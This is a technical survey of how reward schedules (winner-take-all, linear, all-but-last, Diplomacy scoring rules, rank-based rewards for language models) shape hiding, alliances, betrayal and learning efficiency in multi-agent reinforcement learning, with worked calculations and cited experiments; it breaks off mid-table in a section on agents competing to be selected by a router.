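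In a free-for-all, a time-out can count as a loss for everyone. This removes the benefit of stalling for a draw, but discounting can make the penalty ineffective. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 1 at step 800 lowers the return calculated at the start of the game by only 0.0003, so an agent has almost no reason to leave its hiding place early.

Designers can also change what an agent observes about the time limit. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent for a two-player game that sometimes drew games it could have won because it kept repeating the same threat. Part of the fix was to change the agent's input after training so that a draw appeared closer than it was. This does not change the training rewards, but an agent that acts as if it has less time than it does may attack too soon.

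**Curricula and demonstrations.** Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, trained agents for the game's two-against-two mode. Their first opponents stood still, the next moved without laying bombs, and the last laid bombs at random. The agent advanced when it won 55% of its games. Its reward was

α · exploration reward + (1 − α) · game reward, with α = 1 − tanh(1.2x),

where *x* is the average number of enemies that died per game. With no enemy deaths, only exploration counts, so the agent can experiment with bombs without a penalty for killing itself. At an average of one death, the weight on exploration falls to 0.17. When Huynh and colleagues instead reduced this weight on a fixed timetable, the agent failed to get past the second type of opponent.

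Kartal and colleagues used demonstrations during training. In a two-agent version on a smaller board, one of 24 parallel training processes chose its moves by a short search, and the network learned to imitate those moves. The network learned faster than it did with the same method without demonstrations.

Both approaches can leave an agent with habits that suit its teachers or early opponents. In Backplay, a poor demonstration can similarly slow the discovery of better strategies. Backplay also requires a simulator that can start from any recorded position.

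### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to change only the rewards for finishing places in an elimination game with three or more trained agents. The Pommerman results show how hard it is for agents to learn to attack when rewards are rare and delayed, and Fanti's experiments show how rewards for staying alive can discourage fighting. Neither measures the effect of rewarding second or third place. The claim that graded schedules encourage hiding therefore rests on calculations like the one above.

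A direct test could train four copies of a policy under winner-take-all, linear and all-but-last rewards, with the same total reward, nothing for last place, no discounting and the same time-out rule. The researcher would record how often agents attack, when the first one goes out, and whether a rival or an accident caused each death. Repeating the test from both normal and Backplay starts would help show whether agents hide because the reward schedule favours it or because they have not learned to attack safely. Adding discounting, and then subtracting a constant from every reward, would measure how much the sign of the rewards matters.

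## Alliances, attacks on the leader and deciding who wins

An agent can gain by hiding while its rivals fight. Two agents can also gain together at a third's expense, trailing agents can combine against the leader, and an agent that cannot win may decide which rival wins. None of this can happen in a two-player game. The reward schedule affects which of these choices are worthwhile and how much an agent gains by betraying an ally.

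### A player that cannot win

Suppose that agent A leads a three-player game, B is close behind, and C is too far back to win but can make one more attack. If C attacks A, B wins and C stays last. If C attacks B, A wins and C has a 50% chance of overtaking B for second place. C's expected reward is then:

| Schedule | C attacks A | C attacks B |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
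| Linear (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 0 | 1/6 |
| All-but-last (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0 | 1/4 |

Under winner-take-all, C decides who receives the entire reward but gets nothing either way. Board game players call this kingmaking. The graded schedules give C a reason to attack B, the only rival it can overtake, which protects the leader, A. C still decides who wins, but its rivals can now predict the decision. If A were easier to overtake than B, C would have more reason to attack A.

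Graded schedules can leave players indifferent too. Under all-but-last, an agent that is certain to avoid last place gains nothing by finishing higher, even if it could still win. Under the linear schedule, an agent is indifferent only when it cannot change its average finishing place.

When an agent is indifferent, every move has the same expected reward and an average advantage of zero, so on average the policy gradient does not favour any move. The agent's choice then depends on chance and on what its network learned from other positions, but it may still determine which rival wins.

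### Joining forces against the leader

Now suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a winner-take-all game, and B and C have 20% each. B and C can each attack A or stay out. An attack weakens A but exposes the attacker. The table gives B's and C's chances of winning, and A's chance is the remainder.

| | C attacks | C stays out |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks | B 0.35, C 0.35 | B 0.15, C 0.40 |
| B stays out | B 0.40, C 0.15 | B 0.20, C 0.20 |

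The two trailing agents, B and C, both do better if they attack together than if neither attacks. But each does better still if only the other attacks, and does worst if it attacks alone. Each agent's best choice is therefore to stay out, whatever the other does. If they act independently, A keeps its 60% chance.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call this situation an alliance dilemma. To define it, they hold the strategies of all but two players fixed, which leaves a two-player game. Let R be each player's reward if both cooperate and P its reward if neither does. If only one cooperates, it receives S and the other receives T. The game is a dilemma if R > P, R > S, and at least one of the following holds:

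- T > R, so a player gains by exploiting a cooperative partner (greed);
- P > S, so a player loses by cooperating alone (fear).

The example has both, with R = 0.35, P = 0.20, T = 0.40 and S = 0.15. It is also a strict dilemma because 2R > T + S, which means the pair does better by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other.

To see how common alliance dilemmas are, Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random symmetric three-player games with two actions per player and a constant total reward. For the third player, they tried 11 fixed strategies, ranging from always choosing one action to always choosing the other. In 54% of the games, at least one of these strategies created a dilemma for the other two players, and 12% of those games contained a strict one. Dilemmas were more common when the third player was more predictable. The 54% applies only to these small random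 games, but it suggests that alliance dilemmas are not rare.

### Why independent learners miss alliances

Two simple games show how learning fails. In Matching, each of three players picks one of two actions. If one player chooses differently from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get 1/2 each. If all three agree, each gets 1/3.

If the third player always picks action 0, the two learners can beat it by both picking action 1, and they receive 1/2 each. But a learner that switches to 0 still receives 1/2 if its partner picks 1, and it receives 1/3 instead of nothing if its partner picks 0. Switching is therefore better whenever the partner might pick 0. In simulations by Hughes and colleagues, policy-gradient learners that started anywhere except the best solution ended up picking 0, for a reward of 1/3 each.

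The result is worse in Odd One Out, where a player whose choice differs from the other two wins everything. If the third player always picks 0, the two learners' best symmetric strategy is to pick 0 three-quarters of the time, which earns each of them 3/8 on average. The learning rule instead pushed both towards always picking 1, so the third player, which did no learning, collected the whole reward. Small differences in starting points or learning rates also led to very different paths.

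Hughes and colleagues then trained neural networks on a longer game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each. On every turn, a player must give one of its own chips to a rival or discard it. After 15 turns, the player holding the most chips wins a reward of 1, and tied winners share it. If everyone discards, all three finish with no chips and receive 1/3 each. Two players that exchange chips can receive 1/2 each and leave the third with no reward, but each has a reason to accept a chip and give none back.

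Three independent learners stopped giving chips and settled for the three-way draw. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one learner with a scripted partner that returned every gift, one of the other two learned to give chips and shared the win with the scripted partner. Like C in the kingmaking example, the excluded agent could no longer gain from any move, so a term in the training objective that encourages varied behaviour made its choices fluctuate at random.

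### What contracts changed

Hughes and colleagues next gave the agents a way to make binding agreements. At each step, an agent could name a partner, an action for that partner and an action of its own. If two agents made matching offers, the environment forced both to keep the agreement.

When two agents could make contracts and the third was an ordinary learner, the rewards changed from 1/3 each to 1/2 for each contract-making agent and 0 for the ordinary learner. When all three could make contracts, they competed for partners and their rewards fluctuated during training. They also discarded fewer chips than before. In 50 games played after training, agents that signed more contracts tended to finish with more chips.

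A less intrusive version let agents break contracts. An agent had six steps to do what it had promised and lost 1 point if it failed. At first, untrained agents often broke their contracts and so learned not to sign any. Hughes and colleagues solved this by making agents offer a randomly chosen contract at least half the time during training. The agents then learned to form two-player alliances, although they gave fewer chips than with binding contracts.

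These contracts solved the dilemma for the allies, but only by taking the third agent's share. Contracts help if the training is meant to teach agents to form alliances, but they make collusion easier if each agent is meant to compete alone.

### How grading changes the temptation to betray

Hughes and colleagues used only a winner-take-all version of Gifting. To compare reward schedules, we can simplify the game by giving each player one chip and having everyone move at once. The third player always discards, and tied players share the rewards for the places they occupy. The table shows one ally's reward.

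| Schedule | Both give | Both discard | Discards, partner gives | Gives, partner discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| All-but-last | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

A successful alliance is worth the same under all three schedules, because last place receives nothing and the allies share the rest. But an agent that betrays its partner gains an extra 1/2 under winner-take-all, 1/6 under linear and nothing under all-but-last. The betrayed partner also loses less under the graded schedules.

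All three versions are still alliance dilemmas, since giving a chip is never better than discarding it and can be worse. Independent learners might therefore fail in all of them. But if agents meet repeatedly and can punish betrayal, alliances should be easier to maintain when rewards are less unequal, because betrayal is less tempting.

### What a draw is worth in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game about these choices. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player that controls 18 wins outright. Everyone submits orders at the same time. Players can use their units to support each other's attacks or defence, but nothing binds them to do so. Much AI research uses the "no-press" version, in which players cannot send messages.

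Remaining players can also agree to a draw. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) collected more than 150,000 human games, about 60% of which ended in a draw. They note that players fairly often work together to stop a leader and force a draw.

A scoring rule must therefore say what a draw is worth. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, describe the two most common rules. Under draw-size scoring, all surviving players share the reward equally. Under sum-of-squares scoring, a player with C supply centres receives

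C² / (sum of the squares of all players' centres).

An outright winner takes everything under both rules, so both are constant-sum. Suppose three players remain, with 17, 10 and 7 centres, and the two smaller players hold a defensive line that stops the leader from taking an eighteenth centre. The table compares an immediate draw with a draw after the middle player has taken all the smallest player's centres.

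| Centres | Draw-size | Sum-of-squares |
|---|---|---|
| 17, 10, 7 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.66, 0.23, 0.11 |
| 17, 17, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |

If the leader's rival eliminates the smallest player and takes its centres, the leader's reward rises under draw-size scoring but falls under sum-of-squares, so under sum-of-squares the leader should want the smallest player to survive. Sum-of-squares also gives the leader less reason to risk its position for an outright win, which would add only 0.34 to its reward, compared with 0.67 under draw-size.

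The middle player gains from the smallest player's fall under both rules, but betraying its ally could break the line and let the leader win. If the betrayal can end only in a successful takeover or a win for the leader, it is worthwhile when its chance of success exceeds 67% under draw-size and 46% under sum-of-squares. The middle player therefore has more reason to stay loyal under draw-size, which splits the draw equally.

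The smallest player also has more to lose under draw-size if the line breaks, since its share of the draw is 0.33, compared with 0.11 under sum-of-squares. But as long as it survives, taking another centre doesn't increase its draw-size share. Under sum-of-squares, taking a centre from the leader would raise its share from 0.112 to 0.152, and taking one from the middle player would raise it to 0.147. Sum-of-squares therefore slightly favours attacking the leader when both attacks are equally easy and safe.

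### What human players report

Experienced Diplomacy players describe similar effects. In *To Whom Tribute is Due*, published in the hobby magazine Diplomacy World (2020), Brandon Fogel writes that draw-size scoring encourages players to find a good ally quickly and keep it for the entire game, while sum-of-squares scoring encourages them to break the alliance midway and collect centres. Another player complains in the same issue that sum-of-squares kept weak powers in a game when they should have been eliminated, and that players spent the last year grabbing centres. Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum* describes the opposite problem, in which players eliminate minor powers because a draw between fewer players counts as a better result.

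Other tournaments award points by finishing place. *C-Diplo*, an article about one such system, describes an experienced player who finishes with 11 centres and a less experienced ally who finishes with 10. The experienced player receives 50 points and the ally 25, so the leader only needs to stay one centre ahead and doesn't need to betray the ally. Under sum-of-squares scoring, the leader would get only 1.21 times the ally's score, and taking more centres would keep raising the leader's share.

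Centre counts are also a poor measure of who decided the game. *Scoring Draws* describes a game in which several smaller powers held a line against France. Italy finished with six centres and Russia with two, so sum-of-squares would give Italy nine times as much, but either could have let France win. The article therefore proposes counting alliances in a draw instead of individual players.

Scoring by centres can also reward collusion. *Scoring in Diplomacy Tournaments* gives a first-hand account of a player taking five or six centres on the last move by arrangement with another player, and suggests a cap of 18 on the number that count.

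Rewards for losing players can make betrayal less risky if they increase the total reward. In an example from Diplomacy World's *Proposed DipCon Scoring System*, Russia can betray England in an attempt to win. The winner receives 100 points, but Russia would still get 48 if it lost with 16 centres. If a two-way draw gives each player 50, Russia should betray England whenever its chance of winning exceeds about 4%. The threshold is low because the two players receive 148 points in total after a win but only 100 after a draw. If they always shared 100 points, Russia would need more than a 50% chance of winning, however the points were split between winner and loser.

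These are players' opinions and examples, not controlled comparisons, but Fogel's account agrees well with the calculations above.

### How Diplomacy agents were rewarded

Paquette and colleagues first trained their agent, DipNet, to imitate people and then improved it through self-play. The self-play reward was the average of two parts. One part gave 1 point for each centre gained and subtracted 1 for each centre lost. The other gave 34 points to an outright winner or, in a draw, divided them in proportion to centres. In a draw, players with 17, 10 and 7 centres would receive shares of 0.50, 0.29 and 0.21. The leader's share would stay at 0.50 if the middle player took all of the smallest player's centres, so this part of the reward gives the leader no reason to help or prevent that.

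Self-play made DipNet's cooperation less effective. Paquette and colleagues measured how often a unit's support went to another player, and how often the supported order succeeded only because of that support.

| Agent | Share of support given to other players | Share of that support that made a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by imitation | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| After self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |

This resembles the failure of independent learners in Gifting, and Paquette and colleagues likewise connect it to the difficulty that simple policy gradients have in learning to cooperate. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scoring rule, because the imitation agent did not learn from rewards. The change did not make the agent weaker overall. The two versions had similar ratings, and one self-play agent won 14.0% of games against six copies of the imitation agent, while one imitation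 agent won 6.2% against six copies of the self-play agent.

Gray and colleagues trained their agent, SearchBot, on human games to predict final sum-of-squares scores. On each turn, SearchBot used those predictions to search for an approximate equilibrium. In 116 anonymous games against people, mostly under draw-size scoring, it averaged 26.6%, compared with 14.3% for an average player. Scoring all 116 games by sum-of-squares raises SearchBot's average to 30.9%. The choice of rule affects how strong an agent looks, but this difference cannot show that the rule changed how SearchBot played, because the games are the same.

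The mismatch could still have affected SearchBot's decisions. It proposed a draw only if, among other conditions, its predicted sum-of-squares score was lower than the score from an immediate draw. With 17 centres against 10 and 7, SearchBot would value the draw at 0.66, although draw-size scoring would give it only 0.33.

SearchBot also sometimes kept attacking potential allies when another player was about to win. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who reviewed its games, blamed this behaviour for one loss and suggested that the reward might be the cause. Sum-of-squares gives the losers nothing after an outright win, so it provides no reason to let someone else reach 18 centres, though it encourages an agent to keep taking centres from a neighbour while it expects a draw. Gray and colleagues offer other explanations. The search considered only a sample of possible moves, and they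 confirmed that in some positions this sample may have contained no move that could prevent the loss. SearchBot also had less training data for endgames and may have been poor at predicting how others would respond to an attack.

Sum-of-squares remained a common way to evaluate later agents. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used it to score a language model fine-tuned to play no-press Diplomacy. In games against a mixture of agents, DipLLM without search scored 23.0%, ahead of the earlier agent Cicero, also without search, at 20.8%. DipNet, SearchBot and DipLLM differ in their networks, data, training methods and scoring, so comparing them cannot show the effect of the scoring rule. A direct test would train otherwise identical agents under draw-size and sum-of-squares scoring and measure how often they betray allies or attack the leader.

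### Letting the total reward grow

A designer who wants less conflict can separately choose how steeply rewards fall from one finishing place to the next and whether the total reward can grow. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Fixed total | Total can grow |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner scores | The winner receives 1 | The winner's prize grows with every peaceful round |
| Others score too | Sum-of-squares scoring | Welfare Diplomacy |

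When the total reward is fixed, a flatter reward schedule can make betrayal less tempting, but it can't make peace better for everyone. If the total can grow, all the players can share an interest in peace, at least for a while, even in a winner-take-all game.

Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, consider a simple way to let the total score in Diplomacy vary, which is to end the game after a fixed number of years and give each player, for example, the square root of its number of centres. In the position with 17, 10 and 7 centres, the scores would total 9.9. If the middle player took over the smallest, the total would fall to 8.2, because the victim would lose 2.6 points and the attacker gain only 1.0. Risky attacks become less attractive under this rule, but a safe attack is still profitable.

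In the variant Welfare Diplomacy, players receive points each year equal to their number of centres minus their number of military units. The game ends after a fixed number of years with no winner, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible. Disbanding units therefore earns points but leaves centres exposed. If all the players disarm, they can all score more than they would by staying armed.

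Mukobi and colleagues prove that peace can be an equilibrium in a simplified version of the game with at least six players. In this equilibrium, each player claims a neutral centre, and everyone disarms in an agreed year. If one player breaks the agreement, the others take its centres. Earlier disarmament is better for everyone. The agreement can fail if they disarm two years before the end, because a player could then seize undefended centres too late for the others to retaliate.

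Mukobi and colleagues also tested language models from 2023, which have long since been superseded. The models played from written instructions, without any training on the game. GPT-4 achieved the highest welfare when it played all seven seats, while many other models did no better than random play. Players also took far fewer centres from each other than in standard Diplomacy. The two games differ in their rules and instructions as well as their scoring, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

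The peaceful agents were easy to exploit. Mukobi and colleagues built an agent that cooperated until its rivals had largely disarmed or three years had passed, then switched to a policy trained for conquest. Once it had more than ten centres, or two years remained, it disarmed again to collect points. A single exploiter profited. When there were two, the less successful one gained less because they had to share the captured centres. The other players often failed to defend themselves and continued to trust the exploiters long after the attacks began. The peaceful agents could cooperate with copies of themselves, but they didn't retaliate, as the peaceful equilibrium requires.

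## How much an agent learns from each game

An agent needs more games to learn from a reward that gives less information about how well it played. Under winner-take-all, the reward shows only whether the agent came first, so second place gets the same reward as last. Under all-but-last, it shows only whether the agent avoided last place. Under the linear schedule, it shows the agent's exact place.

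### Signal and noise for four equal agents

If one of four equally strong agents improves slightly, its average reward rises, but luck also changes its reward from game to game. We can compare reward schedules by taking the change in expected reward for a small gain in strength, squaring it, and dividing by the variance of the reward. Rescaling the rewards or adding a constant to them doesn't affect this ratio.

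The calculation needs a model of how strength affects finishing place. In the Plackett-Luce model, as Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, define it, each agent has a strength θ and finishes first with probability

exp(θ) / (sum of exp(θ) over all agents).

The same rule then picks second place from the remaining agents, and so on.

If one of four equally matched agents gets stronger by a small amount δ, its chance of finishing first rises from 1/4 by about (1/4)·(3/4)·δ. The variance of the winner-take-all reward is also (1/4)·(3/4), so the square of the rise per unit of δ, divided by the variance, is 3/16, or about 0.19.

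The linear schedule awards 1/6 for each rival beaten. The chance of beating any one rival rises by δ/4, which adds 0.125·δ to the expected reward over three rivals. Dividing the square of 0.125 by the reward's variance, 0.035, gives a ratio of 0.45. Under the all-but-last schedule, the chance of finishing last falls by (13/48)·δ, and the same ratio is 0.39.

| | Winner-take-all | Linear | All-but-last |
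|---|---|---|---|
| Change in expected reward per unit of strength | 0.188 | 0.125 | 0.090 |
| Standard deviation of the reward | 0.433 | 0.186 | 0.144 |
| Ratio | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Games needed, compared with linear | 2.4 | 1 | 1.15 |

Winner-take-all rewards improvement the most, but its reward also varies the most, so it can be the slowest way to tell whether an agent has improved. Hajek and colleagues note that the model used here is equivalent to adding Gumbel-distributed luck to each agent's strength. With that kind of luck, winner-take-all also produced the most effort in Drugov and Ryvkin's model.

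For example, a gain of 0.1 in strength raises an agent's chance of winning from 25% to 26.9%. The agent must play about 2,100 games under winner-take-all for the resulting rise in its average reward to equal two standard errors, compared with about 890 under linear rewards and 1,020 under all-but-last.

Roughly the same comparison applies to a policy gradient. When a single move has little effect on the result, its estimated advantage is mostly luck. The noise in the update then grows with the variance of the reward, while the average update depends on how much the move changes the expected reward. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018) defines an update's signal-to-noise ratio as the squared length of the average update divided by its total variance, and notes that averaging S independent games multiplies this ratio by S. An agent would therefore need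 about 2.4 times as many games per update with winner-take-all rewards as with linear ones to reach the same ratio. If all four seats train the same network, each game provides more data under every reward schedule, so the comparison hardly changes.

*Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (Han and Yang, 2026) finds that, in control problems, noise typically grows relative to signal as a policy approaches an optimum. If this also holds in free-for-all games, a reward schedule with a clearer signal would save the most games late in training.

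### Larger games and elimination games

For *n* equally strong agents, the ratio is (1/n)·(1 − 1/n) under winner-take-all and 0.75·(n − 1)/(n + 1) under the linear schedule. The last column of the table below gives the highest ratio any schedule can reach.

| Agents | Winner-take-all | Linear | All-but-last | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
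| 10 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.95 |

With two agents, every schedule gives the same ratio because all two-player schedules are equivalent. Winner-take-all needs almost seven times as many games as a linear schedule with ten agents, and 74 times as many with 100 agents.

The highest possible ratio for n agents is 1 − (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n)/n. The same expression appears in a theorem by Hajek and colleagues that limits how precisely any unbiased method can estimate strengths from rankings. With four agents, the maximum is 0.479, and the schedule that reaches it is (1, 0.82, 0.55, 0). Tenhou's ranking points for a 4-dan Mahjong player, rescaled to (1, 0.73, 0.55, 0), have a ratio of 0.474.

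These results assume the ranking is built from the top, by choosing a winner first. For an elimination game such as Tron, building it from the bottom may be more natural. Suppose each elimination removes one of the remaining agents with probability proportional to exp(−θ). The winner-take-all and all-but-last columns then swap, so with four agents winner-take-all has a ratio of 0.39 and all-but-last has 0.19. The winner has survived every round, whereas the first agent out may have been unlucky once. Linear rewards keep their ratio of 0.45, still the highest of the three. With 100 agents, winner-take-all needs about four times as many games as linear rewards, compared with 74 times as many when the ranking is built from the top.

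### A clear signal for the wrong objective

In the earlier Tron example, an agent could either finish second every time or gamble, coming first with probability 0.4 and last with probability 0.6. We can estimate how quickly it could tell which plan earns more by dividing the squared difference between their expected rewards by the variance of the gamble's reward. A reward schedule that makes this ratio high helps only if it favours the policy the designer wants.

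| Schedule | Ratio for telling the plans apart | Better plan |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 0.67 | Gamble |
| Linear | 0.30 | Always second |
| All-but-last | 1.50 | Always second |

All-but-last rewards give the clearest signal here, but they train the agent to follow the wrong plan if the designer wants wins. Linear rewards also train the agent to follow the wrong plan, and their signal is weaker than that of winner-take-all rewards. Linear rewards give the clearest signal of the three for detecting a general gain in strength, but not for every choice an agent has to learn.

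### How far more training makes up for a sparse reward

A designer can sometimes add feedback during the game without changing which policy is best. Straka and colleagues tested this in two-player Generals.io, where players capture land and build armies. They trained four runs with only the win/loss reward, and four with an additional reward at each step of

Φ(new position) − Φ(old position).

Potential-based reward shaping adds the change in a function Φ to the agent's reward at each step. Here, Φ is higher when the agent has more land and larger armies than its opponent. Over a whole game, the changes in Φ add up to an amount that depends only on the starting position, so adding them doesn't change the best policy. Suphx's reward for each round has the same form.

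The shaped runs were behind the unshaped runs for about the first 1,500 training iterations. After 24 hours, at around 5,000 iterations, they led by about 150 Elo points and won 75% of direct games against them. After 48 hours, the lead had fallen to 93 points and the win rate to 65%. Two of the four pairs were then level, while the shaped runs in the other two still led by 152 and 219 points.

Doubling the training closed part of the gap on average, though not in every pair. Straka and colleagues trained their final, superhuman agent without shaping, on roughly ten times as much experience. They suggest that the benefit of shaping would shrink further with more training, but they didn't train a shaped agent at that scale.

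Both sets of runs also began with the players' bases close together, so even a weak agent could sometimes win. Without such help, more training may not be enough. In Pommerman, for example, agents given standard training on a win/loss reward learned nothing significant. The experiment tests the effect of how often an agent receives feedback. Because it has only two players, it cannot test how much reward second or third place should earn.

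Straka and colleagues also found that agents learn very little from many moves. In positions where the outcome is already clear, advantages are close to zero. When agents trained on only the quarter of moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative, they learned about as much per game on average, and each iteration took about half the time. However, two of the five runs with this setting began to improve much later than the others.

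### A pass mark based on the agent's own results

An agent that works alone can compete with its own recent results. *Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) trained an agent to pack items into the smallest possible container. The agent received +1 when a result beat a chosen percentile of its last 250 results and −1 when it fell short, with ties decided at random. A perfect packing always received +1. The score needed for +1 rises as the agent improves, much as opponents improve in self-play.

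With the pass mark at the 75th percentile, the agent succeeds about a quarter of the time, as often as one of four equally skilled agents would win under winner-take-all. Laterre and colleagues compared this with pass marks at the 50th and 90th percentiles and with training on the packing score itself. The table shows average scores in later tests, in which the networks chose moves without search. A perfect packing scores 1.

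| Training reward | 2D, 10 items | 2D, 50 items | 3D, 10 items | 3D, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing score | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.807 | 0.762 |
| 50th percentile | 0.953 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.838 |
| 75th percentile | 0.926 | 0.952 | 0.903 | 0.816 |
| 90th percentile | 0.950 | 0.958 | 0.871 | 0.817 |

The 75th percentile pass mark gave the best results during training, but the 50th did as well or better in almost every test. All three pass marks clearly beat the packing score in three dimensions. In two dimensions the differences were small, and the 75th percentile did worse than the packing score.

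If luck followed a Gumbel distribution, the ratio would be 0.48 for a pass mark at the 50th percentile, 0.25 at the 75th and 0.10 at the 90th. The agent did not learn fastest with the lowest pass mark, although these ratios imply that it should have. Laterre and colleagues suggest that the lowest pass mark reinforced too many mediocre packings, while the highest gave the agent too few successes to learn from. A signal that separates average results from poor ones may do little to help an agent find the best ones.

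Differences in problem difficulty also add noise to the method, since an agent may do badly just because it was given a harder problem. Laterre and colleagues had the agent attempt each problem several times so that they could compare attempts at the same problem. This did not help, which they attribute to their problems being similar in difficulty.

### Ranking answers from one language model

It is now common to train language models by comparing several attempts at the same problem. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the others'. If the reward depends on rank within the group, the designer again has to choose a reward schedule.

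These answers are samples from one policy, not independent agents. They cannot see or obstruct each other, so this kind of training provides no evidence about alliances, hiding or attacks on the leader. The incentive to take risks could still carry over, because if only the best of 16 answers earns a reward, the model has reason to try approaches that usually fail but occasionally produce an outstanding answer.

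Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs*, trained models on programming contests that score programs by the quality of their solutions. Their method, RiVER, gives extra reward to the best program. It runs 16 programs on the same ten hidden test cases and ranks them separately on each one. The best program receives 1, other valid programs receive between −0.5 and 0.5 according to rank, and invalid ones receive −1. Moving from second place to first adds 0.5, while most other steps up add about 0.08. A program's final reward is its average over the test cases.

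The larger reward for first place is meant to stop common but mediocre approaches from dominating the update. Suppose one program finishes first and five near-copies of another take the next five places. With evenly spaced rewards from −0.5 to 0.5, the winner receives 0.5 and the five copies receive 1.5 in total, so their approach gets three times the winner's weight in the update. Under RiVER, the winner receives 1 and the copies receive 1.73 in total, so their combined weight is still larger, but by much less.

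In the Plackett-Luce model with 16 equal contestants, the ratio is 0.06 for winner-take-all, 0.66 for evenly spaced rewards and 0.56 for RiVER's schedule when every program is valid. RiVER's schedule therefore emphasises the winner while keeping most of the information about the other places.

Lin and colleagues compared several reward designs on two models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B. The accuracy columns below show averages over three coding benchmarks in which each answer is either right or wrong.

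| Reward | Qwen contest rating | Qwen accuracy | GLM contest rating | GLM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 845 | 48.6% | 805 | 42.8% |
| Raw score | 903 | 48.7% | 886 | 44.7% |
| Winner-take-all | 926 | 48.4% | 915 | 45.0% |
| Evenly spaced ranks | 960 | 48.5% | 931 | 43.9% |
| RiVER | 987 | 51.0% | 962 | 46.2% |

The most informative comparison is between evenly spaced ranks and RiVER, because both rank programs in the same way. RiVER's extra reward for the winner raised the contest rating by 27 points for Qwen and 31 for GLM, and also improved accuracy on the other benchmarks.

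The winner-take-all result is harder to interpret because that version chose the winner by raw score across all test cases, so a test case with unusually large scores could decide the winner. Evenly spaced ranks avoid this problem and gave higher contest ratings, but on the other benchmarks they were no better for Qwen and worse for GLM. Lin and colleagues likewise conclude that more detailed feedback does not by itself make a reward reliable.

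**Tournaments between answers.** Some tasks, such as planning a trip, have no program that can score an answer. A second language model can act as judge, but it may give similar scores to all the good answers. *ArenaRL* describes cases where scores differed by only about as much as the judge's inconsistency. A theorem in *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, shows why this slows learning. With G answers per prompt, the ratio of the true update's size to its noise is at most √G times the ratio of the rewards' standard deviation to their noise level.

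*ArenaRL* instead has the judge compare answers in pairs, showing each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer shown first or second. These comparisons produce a ranking, and each answer's reward is linear in its rank. Comparing every pair of eight answers takes 28 matches, so the paper also tests tournaments with fewer matches. The table shows how often the trained model's travel plans beat reference plans from stronger models.

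| Tournament | Matches for eight answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 16.4% |
| Each answer against one reference answer | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeding uses an initial round of comparisons to keep strong answers from knocking each other out early. It did almost as well as comparing every pair, with half the matches. The test set has only 250 queries, so each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the order of the top three methods is uncertain. All five methods use the same linear reward, so the table shows the effect of ranking answers more accurately, but not how much reward each place should get.

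With 16 answers per prompt, *ArenaRL* reached a win rate of 41.8%, compared with 16.4% for GRPO using the judge's individual scores. Part of this gain may have come about because the judge compared the model's reasoning and tool use as well as its final answers for *ArenaRL*, but scored only the final answers for GRPO.

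## Language-model agents competing to be selected

Many systems use several language-model agents, each with its own weights or instructions, instead of training one model on a ranking of its own answers. Each agent proposes an answer, and a selector adopts one. The selector may be a router (a program that decides which answer goes to the user), a judge, a customer or an audience. This setup is close to winner-take-all by default, because the system usually doesn't use or grade the answers it rejects.

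A designer can use competition to change agents' behaviour either by training them on the outcome, so that their weights shift towards whatever won, or by telling them that only one can win. Training changes what the learning rule reinforces, as in Tron or Pommerman. An instruction works only through the model's response to text, and equilibrium theory gives much less guidance about that response.

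### Selection and contribution

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) analyses training when a router deploys one agent's answer. Let G be the reward for the deployed answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Shared reward gives G to every agent, while winner-take-all gives G to the selected agent and nothing to the others. This prize varies, unlike the fixed prize in a typical game, because the selected agent earns nothing if its answer is wrong.

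In their example, the router deploys agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2. Without agent 1, the router would always deploy agent 2's answer. Agent 1's contribution is the system's expected reward with both agents minus its expected reward with agent 2 alone.

| Who is right | Shared reward | Winner-take-all reward for agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Return taken from agent 2 |
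|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
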